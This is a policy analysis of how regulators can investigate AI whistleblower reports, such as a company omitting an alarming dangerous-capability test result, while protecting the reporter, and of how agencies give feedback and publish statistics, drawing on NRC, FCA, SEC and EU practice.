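Suppose eight people at the engineer's company saw the alarming result. If the agency asks only for that run, her managers will have eight suspects. If it asks for every dangerous-capability test from the same quarter, the suspects will include everyone who saw at least one of those tests, say 120 people. The agency could also ask for a sample of tests that includes the alarming run and its repeat. The table compares these requests, assuming for illustration that the company ran 60 tests that quarter and that an expert needs six hours to review each log.

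| What the agency requests | Logs | People who saw them | Chance that any one of them is the source | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alarming run and its repeat | 2 | 8 | 12.5% | 12 hours |
| A sample that includes both | 12 | 60 | 1.7% | 72 hours |
| Every test in the quarter | 60 | 120 | 0.8% | 360 hours |

These chances assume that the managers have no reason to suspect one person more than another, but in practice they know which result they left out. If they think there is a 50 percent chance that the missing run prompted the request, and otherwise assume the request was routine, they will put the chance that any one of the eight is the reporter at about 6 percent. The widest request then only halves the engineer's risk, instead of cutting it to a fifteenth. It protects her best when the managers do not know that anyone withheld a result.

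Access logs put her at more risk because they can show the company who opened or copied a file, and when. If the engineer downloaded the alarming run's log before she wrote to the agency, and none of the other seven did, the narrow request leaves her as the one obvious suspect. If 25 of the 120 people downloaded at least one log that quarter, the widest request still leaves 25 suspects. The agency should ask her how she got her evidence before it drafts a request, and should not ask her to collect more. A run number and a date may be enough for it to demand the log from the company. The European Commission's anonymous inbox would let the AI Office ask her such questions without learning her name.

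A request can also give her away if it repeats an exact score or a phrase from an internal message, since this could show that she had seen it. When the NRC releases records to the public, it normally removes such details, which it calls "fingerprinting" information. Officials should also check their own letters to the company for these details.

Wider requests take longer. One expert working 40 hours a week would need nine weeks to review all 60 logs, and the company might release the model in the meantime. Wider requests are also less precise. A company asked for one run must produce it, admit that it is gone or lie, but if asked for 60 it can leave one out and call it an oversight, or argue that an aborted run was never a "test".

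An agency can recover some of that precision by asking for an index of every run in the quarter, including failed and repeated ones, with dates, model versions and settings. It can then choose the sample. If the alarming run is missing from the index, that omission is important, but the agency can't raise it immediately without revealing that it knew about the run. It could compare the index with records of computer use, ideally those of an outside cloud provider, and ask about every discrepancy.

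An agency would best protect reporters by asking every large developer for such an index each quarter, whether or not anyone has complained. Managers have little reason to look for an informant when a request arrives on a fixed date. But the agency needs the legal power to ask, and has to set up these requests before it receives a report.

### When to inspect instead of asking

The NRC's conditions would probably rule out a request to the company here unless the danger was urgent, because the request could expose the engineer, compromise an investigation and reach the managers she accuses. An alleger can accept the risk of exposure if she understands that the company may identify her. But the engineer's consent would not remove the other two problems, since the managers who receive the request may be the ones who left out the run and still control the logs.

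The NRC can inspect instead. *Inspections to Review Allegations* (2002), an old procedure that the NRC still lists, explains how to do so discreetly. Inspectors behave as they would on a routine visit and examine the whole area of work around the alleged problem, starting near it "but not too closely". They interview as many of the people involved as they can, one at a time, and include the alleger only if a routine inspection would have included her. If the company asks whether someone has complained, they reply that they cannot discuss it. Their inspection report does not mention the allegation.

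An agency inspecting an AI company could avoid exposing the reporter by reviewing how the company handles all repeated tests and interviewing everyone who runs them. But this approach depends on routine inspections. If the agency has never visited an AI company before, its first visit will look like a response to a complaint, however carefully the inspectors behave.

If the agency sends a request, it should check the answer, as the NRC tells its staff to do. Suppose the engineer's employer replies that a software fault spoiled the first run and cites a fault report. The agency should find out whether the report dates from before the company saw the alarming result, and whether the fault could have produced that result.

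### The evidence an AI inquiry needs

The agency needs the full logs of both runs, not just the final scores. The logs should show what the testers asked the model, how it answered, how they scored the answers and which settings they used. The settings matter because a model may do worse if the testers give it fewer attempts, remove its access to tools or turn on filters that block dangerous answers.

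To repeat the test, the agency also needs access to the exact version of the model used in the first run. Developers save copies as training continues, and two copies with the same product name may behave differently. If the company used a different copy in the second run, a milder result may not show how the first copy behaves.

Internal messages could show why the company repeated the run and who decided what to put in the summary. A message saying "the scoring script is broken", sent before anyone knew the result, would support the company's explanation. The engineer's account would be supported if a manager had asked for settings that "get the number down". Messages are also the evidence most likely to name her, particularly if she argued with colleagues about the missing run before she reported it. The agency should request them for a whole team or project rather than for her alone.

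Companies routinely delete old logs and saved models to free up storage, so some of this evidence may disappear. The agency should therefore begin by telling the company to preserve its records. This notice can be broad, since officials do not have to review everything the company keeps. Telling the company to preserve all test records from the quarter takes almost no work and does not single out the eight people who saw the result. The notice might still prompt a dishonest manager to delete evidence, so an agency that expects this should demand copies at the same time.

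Officials can also record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. A hash can reveal only changes made after it was calculated, so the agency should get one as early as possible. The NRC tells its inspectors to look for erasures in paper records. The equivalents in test records are missing run numbers and files changed after the agency's first letter.

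Judging the evidence takes several kinds of expertise. Suppose the model completed a dangerous task in 9 of 20 attempts in the first run and in 4 of 20 in the second. A model's answers vary between attempts, so even if nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than one time in ten. A lawyer who didn't know this might conclude that the company had weakened the test. If the model had instead succeeded in 90 of 200 attempts and then in 40 of 200, chance would be a very poor explanation. The agency would need someone who can run such tests and analyse the results, an investigator to question the people who wrote the summary, and, if the task concerned a biological weapon, a biologist to judge whether it was dangerous.

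### Who can get and read the records

| Recipient | Power to obtain the records | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand information and evaluate models | A unit of 36 people that evaluates models |
| California's attorney general | Can issue subpoenas in investigations within its remit | Has announced plans to hire an AI expert |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No express power in SB 53 to demand test logs | At least one person with expertise in AI incidents |
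| New York's attorney general | Can issue subpoenas over suspected business fraud or illegality | A new AI unit, announced in November 2026 |
| SEC | Can issue subpoenas over suspected breaches of securities law | Technologists and data specialists, but no known unit for testing AI models |

The AI Office is the best equipped of these to settle a dispute about a test, because it could repeat the test itself. But the AI Act requires the office to state the purpose of any formal request for information, so staff would have to word that purpose broadly enough to protect the engineer. The American offices might have no basis for a subpoena if the missing run revealed a danger but no violation of the law.

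An agency without enough experts can hire outside ones, but few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those people have worked at the companies that build them. Such an expert might recognise the engineer from the details of her report. The agency should ask each expert about ties to these companies before sharing anything from the file, and then share only the logs and settings needed to answer the technical question.

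## Whether feedback changes trust and later reporting

While an agency gathers logs and looks for experts, a whistleblower may hear nothing from it. People who want agencies to reply often argue that whistleblowers assume silence means the agency did nothing, and so stop reporting. But what whistleblowers believe about the agency may not determine whether they report again. A whistleblower who wrongly thinks an agency ignored her might still report to it again, and one who knows it acted might never want to repeat the experience.

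"Feedback" can mean an acknowledgment, a progress report or an explanation of the outcome. Studies often group these together, or combine them with fixing the reported problem, which may affect trust and later reporting more than any feedback does.

### What whistleblowers told Britain's financial regulator

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, sent its *Whistleblowing qualitative assessment survey 2022* (2023) to 68 of its recent whistleblowers, and 21 completed it. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, 15 of them were dissatisfied with how the FCA had handled their report and two were satisfied.

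Seventeen of these people had accepted the FCA's offer of updates, but most did not find the updates reassuring. Some complained that the messages "didn't say if the FCA was investigating or not". Nine had received final feedback, and eight of them were dissatisfied with the outcome. But only one person thought the FCA had badly explained how it would keep whistleblowers' identities confidential.

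The answers fit the claim about belief. Respondents said that the FCA had not investigated properly, and the FCA saw "a direct connection" between this impression and how little it had told them. About a third of the cases that the FCA received and closed from January 2022 led to action, so some respondents may have been wrong. Others were probably right, but the published results do not compare respondents' beliefs with the outcomes of their cases.

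The survey gives less support to the claim that people stop reporting. Just over half of the 21 respondents said they would report to the FCA again, including at least five of the 15 who were dissatisfied. Those who ruled it out gave reasons such as "no report of the outcome", but they also said that the FCA had taken no action, which a better letter would not have changed.

With 21 respondents and no comparison group, the survey cannot show that poor feedback caused any of this. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond.

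### What the FCA changed

In September 2023 the FCA began a six-month trial of fuller closure letters. Supervisors recorded how they had assessed and resolved certain cases, and staff added this to a template letter that also asked whistleblowers what they thought of the feedback. Their answers would be valuable evidence, but the FCA withheld them in *Information on whistle-blowers* (2024), its reply to a freedom of information request, on the ground that publishing them would be likely to prejudice its regulatory work. At the time of that reply, it had not repeated its survey of all whistleblowers.

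The FCA has since adopted fuller letters. According to its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2024/25* (2025), the letters explain what steps it took or did not take, and why, within the limits of secrecy law. The next year, the number of reports rose by 22 percent, from 1,131 to 1,375. The FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) presents this rise as a sign of continued trust. In *Strengthening trust* (2025), an account of the changes, the FCA's whistleblowing manager, Nicholls, had already seen "growing confidence" in a smaller rise, from 551 reports in the first half of 2024 to 596 in the first half of 2025.

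This is only a weak correlation. More misconduct, more publicity or an easier online form could also produce more reports. A closure letter goes to someone who has already reported, so it can influence new whistleblowers only if they hear about it from someone else. People also seem about as willing to identify themselves as they were before the new letters. The FCA points out that 68 percent of whistleblowers gave their contact details, but that share was the same the year before, and in its 2022 survey report the FCA put the share who stayed anonymous at around a third.

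The FCA could have learned more by sending the letters in a random half of suitable cases and counting how many people in each half later reported something else.

### Experiments and records from public services

In *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma*, Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs (2019) describe a randomised experiment on reports about rubbish collection, which they ran with the government of Kampala, Uganda's capital. They recruited residents to send free text messages about waste services, and randomly chose some to hear that the city had received their reports and how it had used them. The city also drew up and carried out weekly plans to deal with the reports.

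This treatment increased participation over several months among the residents recruited earliest, but led to more low-quality reports among newer recruits. Buntaine and colleagues think people revise their expectations each time they report, so the effect of a response should grow with experience. Reporting did not increase when neighbours or community leaders nominated the reporters, or when leaders announced them publicly.

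The experiment supports a causal conclusion about the combined effect of messages and action. It does not show what the messages would have achieved if the city had not removed the rubbish. The residents also received regular prompts and had little to lose by answering, whereas an AI engineer decides on her own whether to report and may lose her job for doing so.

Records from FixMyStreet, a British website for reporting potholes, broken streetlights and similar problems, show a similar pattern. In *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto studied 399,364 reports from 154,957 people. In the raw figures, 24.1 percent of people whose first problem was marked as fixed reported again, compared with 13.6 percent of the others. However, users often mark their own problems as fixed, and those who do are more likely to report again anyway.

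To reduce this bias, the researchers left out people who had marked their own first problem as fixed and adjusted for other differences, such as whether the first report included a photo. They estimated that 18.2 percent of users would report again during the study period if someone else marked the problem as fixed within 35 days, compared with 11.6 percent if nobody did. Sjoberg and colleagues say they cannot estimate causal effects, since people who write better reports may get more repairs and also report more often. This study also cannot separate the effect of the message from the effect of the repair, because the website emails users when someone else marks their problem as fixed.

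### Hospitals and drug safety

Hospitals ask staff to report mistakes and near misses, and many studies have examined why staff don't. *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* followed trainee doctors for 30 months while their hospital introduced a series of measures to increase reporting.

| Stage | Mean reports per month | Increase on the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
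| Baseline | 0.6 | – |
| More education | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Involving the organisation's leaders | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| Feedback to the trainees | 12.3 | 3.5 |
| Financial incentive | 16.6 | 4.3 |

In the study's figures, the increases after education and after money were both larger than the increase after feedback, although the study describes the feedback increase as the most significant. The differences between the measures were not statistically significant. Feedback also came after two other measures whose effects may have continued, so nobody can tell how much of the rise from 8.8 to 12.3 it caused.

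In the *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting*, trainee doctors who had already reported an incident were more likely than those who had not to name the lack of feedback and visible improvement as a barrier. Those who had never reported were less familiar with the system and felt more mental strain about using it. If whistleblowers are similar, better feedback may encourage people who have reported once to report again, but do little to encourage those who never have.

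People who get little feedback may still believe that their reports lead to action. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* surveyed 39 surgeons and trainees. About two-thirds said they heard too little about changes made after reports, yet 28 of the 39 believed that their superiors acted on reports. Doctors may see the changes on their own wards, or know their superiors well enough to trust them. An engineer who writes to a public agency can't see such changes and doesn't know the officials. One nurse in *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, an interview study in South African public hospitals, did react as people usually expect, saying there was "no point" in reporting without feedback.

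Reports of harmful drug reactions are a closer comparison, because they often go to a regulator. In *Adverse event reporting practices in drug-resistant tuberculosis facilities across South Africa*, 86.2 percent of the health workers who had reported a reaction said they had received no feedback from a regulatory body. This shows that a lack of feedback is common, but doesn't measure its effect on later reporting. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 42 percent of health workers said that some kind of feedback would further encourage reporting, though this is only a stated intention. Some also liked receiving follow-up questions, because these showed that someone had noticed their report. An AI regulator that asks the engineer which settings changed between the two runs therefore also shows her that someone has read her report.

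### Why agencies say little

The FCA's main explanation was secrecy law. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires it to keep information confidential, including what it gets from a firm while following up a whistleblower's report, so it cannot simply forward the firm's answers. But after the survey, the FCA decided that it could explain more under the same section. The FCA says its enforcement director, Therese Chambers, promised whistleblowers "as much information as the law allows". An agency that cites secrecy law may therefore be telling whistleblowers less than the law permits.

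Agencies must also be fair to the people a whistleblower accuses. If the engineer learned that officials were investigating a particular manager, she might tell colleagues before the agency had cleared him. The agency could avoid this by describing how it checked the test results without discussing any individual. Employers face the same problem with internal reports. According to legal commentary on JD Supra, some now explain at the start how limited their feedback will be, confirm that an investigation is under way and say more when it ends.

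Feedback can also warn the company about an inquiry, although this risk is much smaller once the inquiry is over. The FCA tries to question firms without revealing that a whistleblower prompted the questions, and sometimes has to use "indirect" methods.

An agency may also still be working on a case when the whistleblower has heard nothing for a long time. The FCA keeps a case open until the firm has completed every step the FCA requires, and some steps, such as changing a computer system, can take a long time. A short message that the case is still open would at least correct the impression that staff had dropped it, though the FCA's whistleblowers complained about updates that contained so little information.

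Some agencies have a better case than others that they lack the staff time to reply to whistleblowers. The FCA closed 1,252 whistleblowing cases in 2025/26. If a letter for each case took half an hour, one official could write them all in 626 hours, or about a third of a working year. At the same rate, the SEC would need about 13 officials to answer a year's tips, complaints and referrals, which makes it easier to understand why it generally doesn't reply. An office for AI reports would probably have far fewer letters to write, but a lawyer and a technical expert might need to check each one.

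An agency can still write to an alleger when secrecy limits what it can say, as the NRC does in its closure letters about security weaknesses. Even without the findings, the alleger learns that the case has ended and whether staff understood what she reported.

### Two ways to close the engineer's report

Suppose an agency gets the logs of both test runs, accepts the company's explanation and closes the case. A bare notice might read:

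> We have completed our review of the information you sent us. We do not intend to take further action. Thank you for contacting us.

A reasoned notice might read:

> You told us that your employer left an alarming test run out of its summary. We examined the logs of both runs, and our specialist concluded that a fault in the scoring software explains the first run's higher result. If you have evidence that the fault did not affect that run, please send it to us within 30 days.

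The engineer cannot tell from the bare notice whether anyone opened the logs, but she can check the reasons given in the other one. She might know that the fault affected only two of the 20 attempts, in which case the agency has made a mistake it can still correct. If secrecy law prevented the agency from mentioning the fault, it could still say that a specialist from outside the company had examined the records of both runs and that they did not support her concern.

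Reasons are useful even when they are disappointing. If the agency admitted in the notice that it had not requested the logs because nobody there could read them, the engineer would probably trust the agency less, but she would know to take her evidence elsewhere.

An agency's reasons do not always persuade the person who reported. In a case decided by the Complaints Commissioner (2026), who reviews complaints about the FCA, a dismissed employee reported their former firm on 30 June 2025. The FCA acknowledged the report the next day and by 9 July had explained that it could not intervene in an employment dispute. The employee replied that the report also described breaches of the FCA's rules, complained to the FCA and then went to the Commissioner, who rejected the complaint in March 2026. Because the FCA had explained its position, the employee could challenge a specific reason before an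 outside reviewer.

### What the evidence supports for AI insiders

The main evidence about trust among AI insiders is AIWI's 2025 survey, in which no respondent from a frontier company had much confidence in the government. AIWI was already citing the survey on the day the EU AI Office opened its whistleblower tool, so respondents were not reacting to a lack of feedback from that office. They seem to have distrusted governments before they could have had a bad experience with any dedicated AI channel.

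Feedback would address only part of that distrust. One insider quoted by AIWI wanted a channel where sharing information was clearly "both authorized and appropriate", and another thought a dedicated channel would make whistleblowing routine. Both were describing what they needed before reporting, so even a good closure letter would come too late. An agency could, however, publish a sample letter or explain in advance what whistleblowers will hear and when.

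AIWI has also developed a survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers barriers to speaking up and how concerns are evaluated. It would be particularly useful to ask people who have raised concerns what they heard back and whether they would report again.

An AI engineer may never have a second danger to report, so whether she stays in contact about the first one may matter more than the Kampala and FixMyStreet findings about repeat reporting. If an agency ignores her, she may go elsewhere. In the FCA survey, 13 of the 21 respondents had gone to the regulator after their employer ignored an internal complaint. AIWI found that the whistleblowers in six named cases all tried internal channels before going outside. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers,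 says that nearly all of them tried an official channel before going to the media or legislators. These accounts leave out people who gave up after being ignored, so they cannot show how often people go elsewhere and how often they give up.

No study described here tests whether a letter alone makes any whistleblower, including an AI insider, more likely to report again. The best causal evidence comes from residents reporting rubbish, and the hospital studies mostly concern staff reporting to their own employer. For AI reports, the stronger reason to explain a decision is that the engineer may be able to correct that decision.

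## What agencies publish about the reports they receive

An agency sends a closure letter to explain one case to the person who reported it. Anyone else who wants to know how the agency treats whistleblowers, including an engineer deciding whether to report, has to rely on the figures it publishes, which vary greatly between agencies.

| Recipient | Reports received | Action taken | Outcomes | Speed |
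|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Monthly tables, by site | Substantiated allegations that led to regulatory action, by site | Substantiated allegations, by site | Allegations still open, by site and year of receipt |
| British prescribed persons | Yearly total | Yearly number on which they decided to act | A written summary | Nothing required |
| EU member states | Yearly total, sent to the Commission | Investigations and proceedings, sent to the Commission | Sent to the Commission | Nothing required |
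| SEC | Yearly total, with the main categories and countries | No figure for tips | Awards granted and denied | No figure for tips |

### The NRC's tables by site

The NRC's *Statistics on Allegations* page links to six tables, which the agency says it updates by the 15th of each month. The first covers all allegations from outside the NRC. The others cover subsets, such as allegations from people on site, those still open and those the NRC has substantiated.

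The NRC groups allegations by the year it received them, so readers can follow one year's allegations until staff have closed them all. According to *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026), the NRC received ten allegations about the River Bend plant in 2023 and 21 about Saint Lucie in 2024. By June 2026, it had substantiated at least one concern in eight of the River Bend allegations and seven of the Saint Lucie allegations. Readers cannot follow one year's cases this way in the Office of Special Counsel's figures, because the cases the office completes in a year often began in earlier years.

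A reader who keeps old editions can also estimate how many cases the NRC closes. The NRC listed ten open allegations about the Columbia plant in Washington State in November 2025 and four in June 2026. It had received two more that year, so it had probably closed about eight. The tables do not show how long each case took.

Readers also depend on the NRC to label its tables correctly. For June 2026 it posted two reactor tables, both headed *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* (2026), and the heading on the longer one is almost certainly wrong. That table lists 41 sites, and its figures match the May edition of the NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* (2026), which includes allegations that led to no regulatory action. The other table lists three sites with one allegation each.

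The longer table contains 129 allegations received since 2022. If the shorter table is right, the NRC cited a violation, issued an order or took similar action in response to only three of them. Companies may have fixed many of the other problems voluntarily, but a reader who knew only the number of substantiated allegations could easily overestimate how often the NRC acted against a company.

### What British and EU law require

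*The Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* (UK Government, 2017) require most prescribed persons to report on each 12-month period starting on 1 April and to publish the report within six months of the period's end. The report must include the number of workers' disclosures that qualify for legal protection and fall within the prescribed person's remit, and the number on which the prescribed person decided to take further action. It must also summarise the action taken and how the disclosures affected the prescribed person's work.

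The regulations do not define "further action". The British whistleblowing charity Protect describes the figure as the number of disclosures that led to a "regulatory response/action", but one regulator might count a phone call to the whistleblower while another counts only formal investigations. On a literal reading, the second figure also excludes disclosures that the regulator received in one reporting year but decided to act on in the next. If the engineer reported on 28 March and the regulator opened an inquiry on 10 April, her disclosure would count as received in the first year but not as acted on in either.

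Regulators can publish the figures separately or, according to Protect's *Guidance for Prescribed Persons*, in a general annual report. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, collects its reports on one web page, *Prescribed persons reports* (2025). Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) includes a page or two in its annual report. ONR's *Prescribed persons reports on disclosures of information regulations* (2020), a reply to an information request, says that ONR met the duty as far as it could while protecting whistleblowers' identities.

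Article 27 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires member states to send the European Commission yearly statistics on reports received, on the resulting investigations and proceedings and their outcome, and, where known, on the financial damage and the money recovered. But a state has to send them only "if they are available at a central level", so it may not have to send any if each regulator keeps its own records and nobody combines them.

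The Directive obliges the Commission to publish its own evaluations, but not the states' statistics. Nowers and Terracol want the Commission to publish the statistics too, and say that a small number of countries already release detailed annual data. Transparency International's *Whistleblowing Authorities in Europe* finds that inadequate data collection still weakens national systems. According to Nowers (2026), in *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*, it also finds that authorities are processing few formally recognised reports. This could be because few people report or because authorities interpret the law narrowly, and public statistics would help show which.

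Article 27 would reveal little about AI in any case. It covers reports to national authorities, so it leaves out those made through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. A report about a hidden test result may also involve no money to recover.

### Which figures show whether an agency acts

The SEC publishes a detailed breakdown of the tips it receives. In fiscal 2025, 28 percent concerned market manipulation and 27 percent concerned fraud in the sale of investments. Tipsters choose these categories themselves, so the breakdown shows what they suspect but not how the SEC responded.

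| Figure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share acknowledged on time | Whether reports reach the agency's staff | An automatic reply may count |
| Share investigated | Whether staff look into reports | A single phone call may count |
| Share substantiated | How often the agency confirms a concern | An agency can raise it by accepting only the strongest reports |
| Median time to closure | How long a typical case takes | It may leave out cases that are still open |
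| Reasons for closing | Whether reports were wrong, outside the agency's remit or too much work | Broad categories can combine all of these |

An agency should publish the number of reports it receives, investigates and substantiates together. Suppose one agency receives 100 reports, investigates 10 and substantiates 8, while another receives 100, investigates 60 and substantiates 24. If they published only the share of investigated reports they substantiated, the first would look more successful, at 80 percent compared with 40, even though it substantiated a third as many reports.

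The median has a similar weakness. If an agency closes eight of 20 reports in 30 days each and leaves the other 12 open for two years, the median for closed cases is 30 days, even though most of the whistleblowers are still waiting after two years. An agency can correct this impression by also publishing the number and age of its open cases, which the NRC partly does.

### Why a rise is hard to interpret

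Allegations from people on site rose sharply at both Saint Lucie and Quad Cities in 2024, but the NRC found a chilled work environment only at Saint Lucie. That finding is consistent with the NRC's later tables, which show that by June 2026 it had substantiated a third of the 2024 allegations about Saint Lucie and at most one of the 11 about Quad Cities.

The number of allegations also depends on how many people work at a site. At the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the NRC received 38 allegations from people on site in 2021, 28 in 2022 and five in 2023. The NRC dates the start of operations to August 2022 for one reactor and July 2023 for the other. Allegations probably fell more because construction workers left than because of any change in trust.

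To allow for this, the NRC sets a higher threshold for taking a closer look at larger sites. At a site with two reactors, allegations from people on site must exceed three times the median for operating plants, as they did at Saint Lucie and Quad Cities in 2024. An AI regulator could similarly compare the number of reports about each company with the number of people who work on dangerous-capability tests there.

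The two prolific senders account for the whole increase in tips to the SEC between fiscal 2023 and 2024. *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*, a commentary by the law firm Carlton Fields, reports that their tips rose from about 7,000 to 14,000, while everyone else sent about 11,000 each year. An agency can show this distortion by publishing the number of people who reported alongside the number of reports, although it can only estimate how many anonymous reports came from the same person.

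A fall in allegations is also hard to interpret. Allegations about Saint Lucie dropped from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025. Inspectors found no new problems there in March 2025, so the workplace may well have improved, but allegations would also have fallen if workers had stopped believing that the NRC could help them.

### When the total points to one company

The California attorney general's annual figures on AI reports must be "aggregated", but aggregation does little to hide which companies the reports concern if the figures cover very few companies. In January 2026, LawAI counted only one large frontier developer, OpenAI, so a total for that group would have covered OpenAI alone.

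The number may have grown, but no newer count appears to be public. A reader could start one from the frameworks for managing catastrophic risk that large frontier developers must publish, but would still have to check each company's training compute and revenue.

Naming the company does not necessarily identify the employee, but describing the subject of a report can make the employee easier to identify. Suppose 300 covered employees work at the frontier developers and 12 of them report in a year. A manager who knows only the total would put the chance that any one employee reported at 4 percent. If the attorney general adds that two of the reports concerned biological weapons tests, and eight people run those tests, the chance for each of those eight rises to 25 percent.

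British law bars prescribed persons from identifying the worker or the employer in their reports. The NRC names reactor sites and publishes their counts, many of which are only one or two. It gives no figures for vendors or most users of radioactive material, because a small workforce makes it easier to work out who reported. The NRC's approach suits AI better, because a ban on identifying the company might stop California from publishing even a total. The attorney general should therefore avoid any category that points to a small team.

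### A table California could publish

Suppose the attorney general receives 12 reports in a year and withholds any count from one to three that describes an outcome or a subject. The office would publish only the first and third columns of this table.

| Measure | Office's records | Published | Cost in confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 12 | 12 | Companies learn that someone reported, which matters most if the total is one or two |
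| Acknowledged within seven days | 11 | 11 | Almost none |
| Inquiry opened | 7 | 7 | A company may connect a recent request for records with a report |
| Substantiated | 2 | Withheld | A company found at fault may conclude that an employee reported it |
| Not substantiated after an inquiry | 2 | Withheld | A cleared company may still look for the person who reported it |
| Closed without an inquiry | 4 | 4 | Little, if the office never contacted the company |
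| Still open | 4 | 4 | A company may expect more questions and start looking for the source |
| Median days to closure | 90 | 90 | Little, unless only one or two cases closed |
| Subject: false or missing information | 6 | 6 | Suspicion may fall on people who prepare or check such information |
| Subject: anything else | 4 unreported incidents, 2 dangers with no breach | 6 | Little, because the office has combined the two groups |

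If the office withheld the number for only one outcome, a reader could find it by subtraction. With two withheld, the reader knows that they add up to four but not whether the office substantiated one, two or three reports. The reader can also work out that one acknowledgment was late and that one open report had not yet led to an inquiry, but the office has little reason to hide these facts because they describe its own work.

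The public would lose the number of substantiated reports, which is probably the figure it most wants. The office could instead publish that number every three years. At the same rate, it would have substantiated six of 36 reports, which is enough to publish under its own rule. The three-year periods should not overlap, because readers could compare overlapping totals to learn about individual years.

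The table would also include reports that nobody had assessed, which SB 53 does not require. The first annual report is not due until January 2027, so the attorney general could use this format from the start.

### Whether publication changes what agencies do

There is good evidence that outsiders use the figures agencies publish, but little evidence that agencies behave differently because of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, used the NRC's tables in its *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8* to check whether the agency was meeting its goal of resolving allegations within 180 days. The group found only five allegations from 2009 still open and concluded that the NRC was largely meeting the goal. It also compared the statistics to a connect-the-dots drawing without the numbers, because readers cannot see what each allegation was about.

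The NRC's own use of its figures is more encouraging, since staff review the working environment at a plant when its count is high, but they could do this without publishing the figures. Britain is not a clear test either. ONR's annual reports have included whistleblowing records since 2015/16, before the 2017 regulations took effect, so the legal duty did not prompt ONR to start.

Publication could also make an agency's work worse. If legislators judge an office by how quickly it closes reports, its managers have a reason to close the engineer's report once the company blames a software fault, because checking that explanation might take months. The SEC's internal examination targets helped pull its staff away from Madoff's firm, and a published target could create the same pressure.

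The NRC's handling of Peach Bottom would have looked good in such figures, because the agency closed the allegation about sleeping guards as unsubstantiated in only about five months.

Agencies could reduce this risk by publishing how many closed cases they reopened and how many whistleblowers disputed the outcome. Neither figure would include errors that nobody noticed. To find those errors, an outside auditor would need to re-examine a random sample of closed reports each year and publish how often the agency had failed to check the company's answer. With only 12 reports, the auditor could read them all.
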